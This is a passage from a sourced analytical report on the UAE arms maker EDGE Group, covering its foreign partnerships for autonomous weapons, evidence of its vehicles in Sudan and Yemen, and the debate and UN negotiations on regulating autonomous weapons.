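EDGE's most important foreign partner for autonomous aircraft is Anduril, a Californian company founded in 2017 that makes drones and military software. SIPRI ranked it 80th for 2025, when its arms revenues more than doubled to $2.0 billion, still less than half of EDGE's. In November 2025 the two companies announced a joint venture, the EDGE–Anduril Production Alliance, which is to make, sell and maintain autonomous systems in the UAE.

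Its first product is Omen, an uncrewed aircraft that takes off vertically from its tail, without a runway, then tips over to fly on its wings. This is difficult because hovering takes far more power than cruising. According to Calibre Defence's *Omen UAV unveiled by EDGE and Anduril*, Anduril began work in 2019 and flew dozens of smaller test aircraft before it "hit a wall with propulsion technology". Anduril solved this with a hybrid system from Archer Aviation, an American air-taxi company. Electric motors turn the propellers, and a combustion engine runs a generator that recharges the batteries in flight.

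Omen is about three metres tall and weighs roughly 1,000 pounds (450 kg), according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Joins Forces With Edge On New Omen Tailsitter UAS*. The companies say two people can carry, assemble and launch it within minutes, which seems optimistic at that weight. Anduril wants it to carry three to five times as much as other drones in its size class. The companies had not published full specifications when they announced the first sale.

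That sale was of 50 aircraft to a customer in the UAE. Shane Arnott, who leads the project at Anduril, could not tell reporters which Emirati body was buying them. He said Omen was not inherently military and that its role would depend on the equipment fitted to it.

The joint announcement on Zawya lists maritime surveillance, resupply, air defence sensing and relaying communications among Omen's uses, along with civilian work such as restoring phone coverage after a disaster. It does not mention an armed version. An unarmed Omen could still contribute to an attack, for example by finding a ship and passing its position to a missile crew.

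Lattice, Anduril's command-and-control platform, may matter more to EDGE than the Omen aircraft. It uses AI to combine data from many sensors into one picture. Another version, Lattice for Mission Autonomy, will let several Omens fly as a swarm, coordinating their routes, sharing what they detect and changing their behaviour during a flight. This coordination does not determine who would approve an attack if Omen or a later product carried weapons.

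EDGE can use Lattice only on new and existing systems within the scope of the joint venture, so it could not install it on every drone in its catalogue. The Hunter 2-S, for instance, would qualify only if the two companies brought it into the venture. Arnott described the technology Anduril had developed earlier as "background" intellectual property, which Calibre Defence took to mean that the American company would keep ownership of most of it. The partners would presumably share what they develop while turning Omen into a finished product.

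Anduril has put $850 million into its general work on autonomous missions and vertical take-off, including the technology behind Omen. EDGE is adding nearly $200 million, which is meant to take Omen itself from a concept into service.

The partners plan to reach full-rate production by the end of 2028. The venture would build aircraft in the Emirates for the UAE and other allies, and Anduril expects to build those for American customers at its factory in Ohio. Arnott told Breaking Defense (2025) that Emirati production would "very likely" take place at an EDGE facility. Anduril is also setting up a research and simulation centre of about 4,600 square metres in the UAE.

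When EDGE and Anduril announced their joint venture, it still needed final approval from both the US and UAE governments, according to Defence Industry Europe's *EDGE and Anduril to launch joint venture in UAE*. It is unclear whether both have since approved it. Individual projects within the venture may also need their own approval.

The companies seem to have designed the arrangement to make export approval easier. The basic aircraft and the core of Lattice are non-military items, and most of the sensitive technology is in the equipment Omen carries, according to DroneXL (2025). Military export controls would apply once Omen carried military mission systems. Without them, Omen might still need an American licence, because the United States also controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, but those rules are generally less strict.

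This matters most for exports. EDGE wants to export Omen from Abu Dhabi, but American law often requires a buyer to get permission before passing controlled technology to someone else. The US government could therefore block an Emirati factory's sale to a third country.

### Israeli sensors and control systems

The UAE and Israel established diplomatic relations in 2020, and EDGE began working with Israeli arms companies within months. In November 2021 Abu Dhabi Ship Building and the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) agreed to develop the 170M, an uncrewed vessel for tasks such as surveillance, submarine detection and clearing mines. The Emirati shipyard designs and assembles the vessel, and IAI develops the autonomous control system. The partners showed a finished vessel off Abu Dhabi in February 2023, so this project has gone further than most, though the demonstration doesn't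 mean that anyone has bought one.

In January 2025 EDGE agreed to buy 30% of ThirdEye Systems for about $10 million. ThirdEye's cameras pick up the heat of small drones, and its AI software distinguishes the drones from other objects in the sky. The cameras, unlike radar, send out no signal that an enemy could detect. The deal would give EDGE a stake in a company with experience in target recognition. EDGE has published less about this ability in its own weapons than about any other.

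In both deals, the Israeli partner supplies the sensing or decision-making technology. Israel requires licences for defence exports, so EDGE's use of this technology depends partly on relations between the Israeli and UAE governments.

### Brazilian missiles and engineers

In Brazil, EDGE has mostly bought companies. In 2023 it acquired half of SIATT, a missile maker that works on MANSUP, an anti-ship missile for the Brazilian navy. EDGE is helping to fund a longer-range version. In 2024 it bought 51% of Condor, which makes tear gas, rubber bullets and other weapons for police forces. Condor adds sales and foreign customers, but little that would help EDGE build an autonomous weapon.

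In July 2026 EDGE agreed to buy Akaer, a Brazilian aerospace engineering company that has designed parts of the Swedish Gripen fighter. The purchase would give EDGE aircraft designers, who are scarce in the UAE. Together, Akaer and SIATT could let EDGE develop more of a missile or drone within the group, although many of the engineers would be in Brazil and subject to Brazilian export law.

### European shipyards and a Paris office

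EDGE's largest industrial partnership in Europe is with Fincantieri, the Italian shipbuilder. In 2024 the two set up MAESTRAL, a joint venture in Abu Dhabi in which EDGE holds 51%. It started with an order from the Emirati state for ten coast guard patrol vessels, worth about €400 million.

The group has also bought a majority stake in ANAVIA, a Swiss maker of uncrewed helicopters, and expanded its operations in Switzerland. It has agreed to cooperate with 4iG, a Hungarian telecommunications group that has moved into defence.

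In June 2026 EDGE launched EDGE Europe in Paris and announced cooperation with the French arms procurement agency, the engine and navigation company Safran, and Italy's Leonardo. Safran could supply parts that are difficult to develop from scratch, such as small jet engines and navigation units that work without GPS. The French agency could help EDGE enter a market that usually favours European suppliers. These are only possibilities for now, and a cooperation agreement does not commit the French government to buy anything.

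The deals differ widely in how firm they are:

| Partner | What it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anduril (US) | Omen aircraft, access to Lattice | Joint venture announced; 50 aircraft ordered; approvals pending in November 2025 |
| IAI (Israel) | Control system for the 170M vessel | Signed development agreement; vessel shown in 2023 |
| ThirdEye (Israel) | AI-based drone detection | Agreed purchase of a 30% stake |
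| SIATT (Brazil) | Anti-ship missiles | Completed purchase of a 50% stake |
| Condor (Brazil) | Police weapons | Completed purchase of a 51% stake |
| Akaer (Brazil) | Aircraft engineering | Agreed purchase, July 2026 |
| Fincantieri (Italy) | Shipbuilding, through MAESTRAL | Joint venture with a signed order |
| ANAVIA (Switzerland) | Uncrewed helicopters | Completed purchase of a majority stake |
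| 4iG (Hungary) | Defence and communications technology | Agreement to cooperate |
| French procurement agency, Safran, Leonardo | Possible market access and components | Cooperation announced, June 2026 |

### How dependent is EDGE on foreign technology?

The UAE armed forces still buy many of their weapons abroad, despite the policy of self-sufficiency. The United States supplied 42% of the country's arms imports in 2021–25, according to Al Defaiya's *SIPRI* (2026). Total arms imports were 15% lower than in the previous five years. EDGE replacing foreign products could explain some of the drop, but deliveries of expensive items such as fighter jets also vary with individual contracts.

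Import figures are a poor guide to EDGE's reliance on foreign suppliers, because they mostly reflect finished weapons that the armed forces buy. The origin of the engines, chips, sensors and software in EDGE's products would be a more useful measure, but the company has not published a breakdown.

EDGE seems to depend on foreign partners more for some products than for others. It probably relies on them less for guided bombs than for many of its other weapons, but even Al Tariq began as a joint project with the South African arms maker Denel. Its warships use foreign designs, and the 170M has an Israeli control system. Omen's propulsion and the software that coordinates the aircraft are American.

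Buying a company gives EDGE more control than signing a partnership. As the owner, it can direct research and keep the designs, and the company cannot easily end the relationship. But exports still need licences. Milrem's robots fall under Estonian and EU rules, and a Swiss or Brazilian subsidiary must obey local law.

European governments can withdraw export licences, as Italy did in January 2021 when it revoked permits to export bombs and missiles to the UAE and Saudi Arabia because of the war in Yemen. Italy did not lift the restrictions on the UAE until April 2023. Fincantieri and Leonardo are both Italian, and the Italian state is a major shareholder in each.

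Software creates a longer dependence than most hardware. A navy can sail a corvette for years after falling out with the shipyard that designed it, as long as it can find spare parts. Anduril continuously updates Lattice, its software platform. If Washington or Anduril stopped the updates, Omen might keep flying, but it would probably struggle to recognise new objects or cope with new kinds of jamming.

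## What are the human rights objections, and what rules apply to autonomous weapons?

There are two human rights objections to EDGE's products. The first is about who ends up using them. Investigators have photographs of a Sudanese paramilitary force using EDGE-made armoured vehicles. The second is about what autonomous weapons might do, and it rests mostly on argument, because nobody has publicly documented an EDGE weapon choosing its own target. The vehicles in Sudan have human crews, so they are not evidence about autonomy.

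### Nimr vehicles in Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. By November 2024 the war had killed more than 23,000 people and driven more than 11 million from their homes. That month, Amnesty International's *Sudan* reported that the RSF was using Nimr Ajban armoured personnel carriers, which EDGE makes in the UAE. Amnesty verified social media pictures of carriers that the Sudanese army had destroyed or captured. Several of these vehicles had a French protection system called Galix.

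Galix connects sensors to launchers for smoke, decoys or projectiles, according to *French weapons in Sudan 'in violation of UN embargo'*. Its manufacturer, Lacroix, advertises it partly as a way to "actively neutralise hostile personnel". Galix is the closest to an autonomous system in this case, but a photograph of a wreck cannot show whether a sensor or a crew member set off the launchers.

The pictures are good evidence of the vehicles' type but weaker evidence of how they reached Sudan. Ajbans have carried Galix since at least 2017, two years before EDGE existed, so these vehicles could be older than the group. Amnesty did not say when they were built or how they entered Sudan. The UAE armed forces could have passed on old stock, EDGE could have sold new vehicles, or another buyer could have resold them. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the UN Security Council had received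 pictures of British-made engines from Nimr vehicles in Sudan. An engine's data plate could help date a vehicle but would not identify who supplied it.

The UN arms embargo covers only Darfur, in western Sudan, so whether the carriers violate it depends on where they are. Amnesty had found them in various parts of the country and called their use a likely violation. BBC's *French weapons used in Sudan war despite UN arms embargo* (2024) placed them in Darfur. The European Union has banned arms transfers to all of Sudan since 1994, but its embargo binds France and not the UAE.

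This is partly why Amnesty asked the French government to make Lacroix and its partner KNDS France stop supplying Galix to the UAE. Amnesty wrote to both companies and to a French government office on 15 October 2024, and none had replied when it published a month later. It reported no response from EDGE.

### Bulgarian mortar rounds and International Golden Group

In November 2024 fighters allied with the Sudanese army captured an RSF supply convoy in North Darfur and filmed crates of 81 mm mortar rounds. France 24 traced the rounds to the Bulgarian manufacturer Dunarit, which had sold them to International Golden Group, an Abu Dhabi company that supplies the UAE armed forces. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Bulgaria had told UN investigators it exported rounds with the same serial numbers to the UAE in 2019. Bulgaria said it had never given permission to re-export them.

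The serial numbers tie these rounds to one sale, which the photographs cannot do for the Nimr vehicles. But EDGE did not own International Golden Group when the company bought the rounds. It took its majority stake in January 2024, more than four years after the export but before the convoy reached Darfur.

EDGE's responsibility therefore depends on who held the rounds in between. If they were in an army depot, the armed forces or someone with access to their stores probably passed them on. If they were still in an International Golden Group warehouse in 2024, the transfer may have happened while EDGE owned the company. The public evidence does not show who held them.

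### The UAE's denial

In January 2024 a UN panel of experts said there were credible reports that the UAE was sending the RSF weapons several times a week through an airport in eastern Chad. The UAE denies arming the RSF and said the flights carried humanitarian aid, including supplies for a field hospital.

In May 2025, Amnesty also identified Chinese guided bombs and howitzers in Sudan. The UAE was the only country known to have imported that model of howitzer, so Amnesty concluded that it had almost certainly re-exported them. The UAE rejected this too. Sudan had also sued the UAE at the International Court of Justice for complicity in genocide, but the court dismissed the case that month for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the facts.

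Together, the vehicles, mortar rounds and howitzers make it more likely that the Emirati state supplied them deliberately than that they leaked out in unrelated incidents. The evidence against EDGE as a company is only that it made one of the three items, which does not show that it organised any of the supply.

This defence is weaker for a state-owned company than it would be for a private manufacturer. Rashid observed that the group's growth has brought more scrutiny of how and where its systems are used. That growth has also raised doubts about whether a country can be both a neutral hub and a major arms exporter.

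### Militias in Yemen

The Yemen case is older, and it is clearer how the weapons reached the fighters. The UAE joined the Saudi-led war against the Houthi movement in 2015, and it trained, paid and equipped Yemeni militias to fight on the ground. Amnesty reported in February 2019 that the UAE was passing armoured vehicles, mortars and machine guns to these militias, some of which had been accused of torture and other war crimes. Amnesty relied heavily on footage of the militias using the weapons. The equipment they received included Nimr vehicles.

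In Yemen, before the war in Sudan began, the UAE itself gave Nimr vehicles to militias it openly backed. EDGE was formed nine months after Amnesty's report, but Nimr already belonged to the state-owned company that later became part of EDGE. Amnesty also accuses the UAE of repeatedly breaching UN arms embargoes, including the one on Libya.

### The case against autonomous weapons

The second objection is to letting machines make life-and-death decisions, and it would apply even if every EDGE weapon stayed with the UAE armed forces. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) describes this danger as software determining where, when and against what a weapon uses force.

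One objection is that there may be no one to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target. The title of Stanciuc (2026) sums it up: ‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’. Suppose a drone mistakes a family's lorry for a military vehicle and destroys it. A court can't punish the drone, and to convict a person of a war crime, prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge. The commander may have had good reason to trust the weapon. The engineer who trained its recognition software may have done so years earlier, without knowing where it would be used.

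Defenders reply that a commander still chooses the weapon, the area and the time, and can be held responsible for a reckless choice. The state also owes reparation for its forces' violations, even if no individual is guilty. This answers much of the objection, but criminal law still has a gap when nobody could have foreseen the mistake.

For the Hunter 2-S, the accountability gap looks small as long as the remote pilot really chooses the target. A pilot who only had time to confirm the software's suggestion would take the blame for a decision largely determined by the software.

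Another argument is based on the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can recognise a tank much more easily than it can make either of these judgements. A surrendering soldier can look much like one who is fighting in a heat sensor's image, and whether civilian harm is excessive depends on what the attack is meant to achieve.

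Attackers must also cancel a strike if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This can be difficult even with weapons that do not choose their own targets. At 167 km/h, a Shadow 50 needs about an hour and a half to reach a target 250 km away. Its data link covers only the first 100 km, so without a relay aircraft it would be out of contact for about the last 54 minutes. If a bus stopped beside the target in that time, nobody could call the munition back. A cruise missile can raise the same problem, but it usually arrives much sooner.

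Human Rights Watch also warns of an arms race, a lower threshold for going to war, and the spread of these weapons. The evidence from Sudan and Yemen is most relevant to their spread. Small loitering munitions are easier to smuggle than armoured vehicles. Requiring human approval protects civilians only if the people using the weapon want to protect them, and a militia might not.

### Precision, speed and mass drone attacks

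Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines could do less harm than frightened or exhausted soldiers. A machine doesn't shoot out of revenge, and it can risk waiting for a clearer view. A small guided munition can also replace a much larger bomb. But a weapon's precision doesn't help if the person who chose the target judged wrongly.

Speed is a stronger argument for autonomy, at least in air defence. SkyKnight's operator may have only seconds to react to a rocket, and less if several arrive together. Iran's drone attacks in 2026 made this a practical problem for the UAE, because a defence that needed human approval for each shot could fail if enough drones attacked at once.

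Jamming gives attackers a reason to want autonomy too. Once the enemy cuts a drone's radio link, the drone can finish its attack only if it doesn't need a pilot's approval. This is probably the hardest military argument for critics to answer, because it applies to weapons that find and attack vehicles and people.

The arguments about speed and mass attack don't apply well to the Hunter family, because Hunters can search for between 12 minutes and two and a half hours, which usually leaves time for a person to look at the video. Treating SkyKnight and Hunter alike because both are called "autonomous" would make the case for a ban look weaker than it is, or the case for Hunter look stronger.

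Most supporters of a treaty already make a similar distinction. According to Human Rights Watch, they want to ban weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, as well as those that target people, and regulate the rest. Under such rules, states could probably keep SkyKnight with limits on where and how long it runs in automatic mode. The RW-24 Seeker would be much more likely to be banned if it searches for its own targets. The Hunter 2-S would probably be legal as EDGE now describes it.

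### What critics have said about EDGE

Amnesty named EDGE as the maker of the vehicles in Sudan, but its complaint was not about autonomy. The most specific outside assessment of autonomy in EDGE's weapons is Hitoshi Nasu's assessment of the Hunter 2-S, which is fairly favourable. In January 2024, Human Rights Watch listed China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as countries investing heavily in autonomous weapons. It did not list the UAE, although EDGE had won its $300 million Hunter order almost a year earlier.

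An AI incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists EDGE's joint venture with Anduril as a hazard. The entry, *US-UAE Joint Venture to Develop AI-Powered Autonomous Military Drones*, gives injury, death and human rights violations as possible harms. This is weak evidence against EDGE because the entry records no actual harm and its reasoning would apply to almost any military drone that uses AI. AI also wrote the entry from press coverage, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view.

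### Human control at EDGE

EDGE's clearest public commitments to human control apply to particular products. The "man-in-the-loop" label on the Hunter munitions describes their design, and EDGE could change that design or sell a version without a human in the loop. Milrem's policy on human control does not cover Halcon's munitions or SkyKnight.

A useful group-wide policy would specify who identifies a target, how long the operator has to check it and whether the operator can stop an attack once it has begun. It would also need to cover customers, who may want to switch the safeguards off.

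### The law of war and weapons reviews

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the ordinary law of war applies to them. The UAE is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that requires states to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions when attacking. Article 36 also requires a state to review each new weapon it develops or acquires to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

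This duty falls on the UAE as a state. EDGE has no separate obligation, but the armed forces can hardly review a swarm properly without EDGE's test data. A serious review of the Hunter 2-S would have to measure how often it misidentifies objects, in what weather and under what jamming. States do not have to publish their reviews, and most keep them secret, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough an Emirati review is. A software update could also change how a weapon recognises targets, which would be a good reason to review it again.

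### The UAE's votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, expressing concern about them and asking the secretary-general to collect states' views. The UAE abstained, along with China, Israel, Saudi Arabia and seven others. It voted in favour a year later, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

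| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | In favour |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | In favour or did not vote |

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names every state that opposed the resolution or abstained, and the UAE is not among them. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed another resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* counts 163 states in favour, but that total does not show how the UAE voted.

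The UAE moved from abstaining to voting in favour, but this committed it to little, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states and these ones mainly asked for more discussion. The governments of EDGE's foreign partners have been less supportive. Estonia, where Milrem is based, abstained in 2024. The United States voted in favour that year but against in 2025, when Israel also voted no.

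### The Geneva talks

The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members, which include the UAE, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support.

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The next month, CCW members agreed only to work on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let them draft possible rules without promising that the rules would be binding.

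By August 2026 the deadline was close, and the UN and the Red Cross repeated their appeal. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted the warning: "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line." On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

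At the CCW's review conference in November, Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. But the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and its 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

Stanciuc attributes the failure to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. The United States also opposed stronger terms, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and the final agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

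It is harder to tell what the UAE wants from these talks. It belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries that has called for a binding instrument at the CCW. But a joint statement is weak evidence of what the UAE, with its growing arms industry, would accept. The consensus rule also makes it easy for a government with doubts to stay quiet and let Russia object.

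A treaty on autonomous weapons might not bind the UAE. A new CCW protocol would apply only to states that accepted it. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the UAE has joined neither of those treaties.

### Which export rules bind EDGE?

The UAE requires permits for exports of listed military and dual-use goods. These permits are a weak outside check on EDGE, because the company and the permit system both answer to the same small group of leaders. UN Security Council embargoes, including the one on Darfur, are binding on the UAE.

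The Arms Trade Treaty would go further, forbidding exports that a state knows would be used for war crimes. The UAE signed it in 2013 but has not ratified it, so it has only the much looser duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The UAE is also outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members control exports of drones with a range of 300 km or more, even if they carry small payloads. EDGE advertises a range of 295 km for both Shadow munitions. Staying below 300 km could make it easier to buy parts from countries that follow the regime, though the figure may be a coincidence.

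Foreign export licences, such as those for Milrem's robots, may restrain EDGE more in practice, but this kind of control can fail. Bulgaria had not allowed the UAE to pass on Bulgarian mortar rounds, and it learned where they were only after fighters in Darfur filmed the crates.
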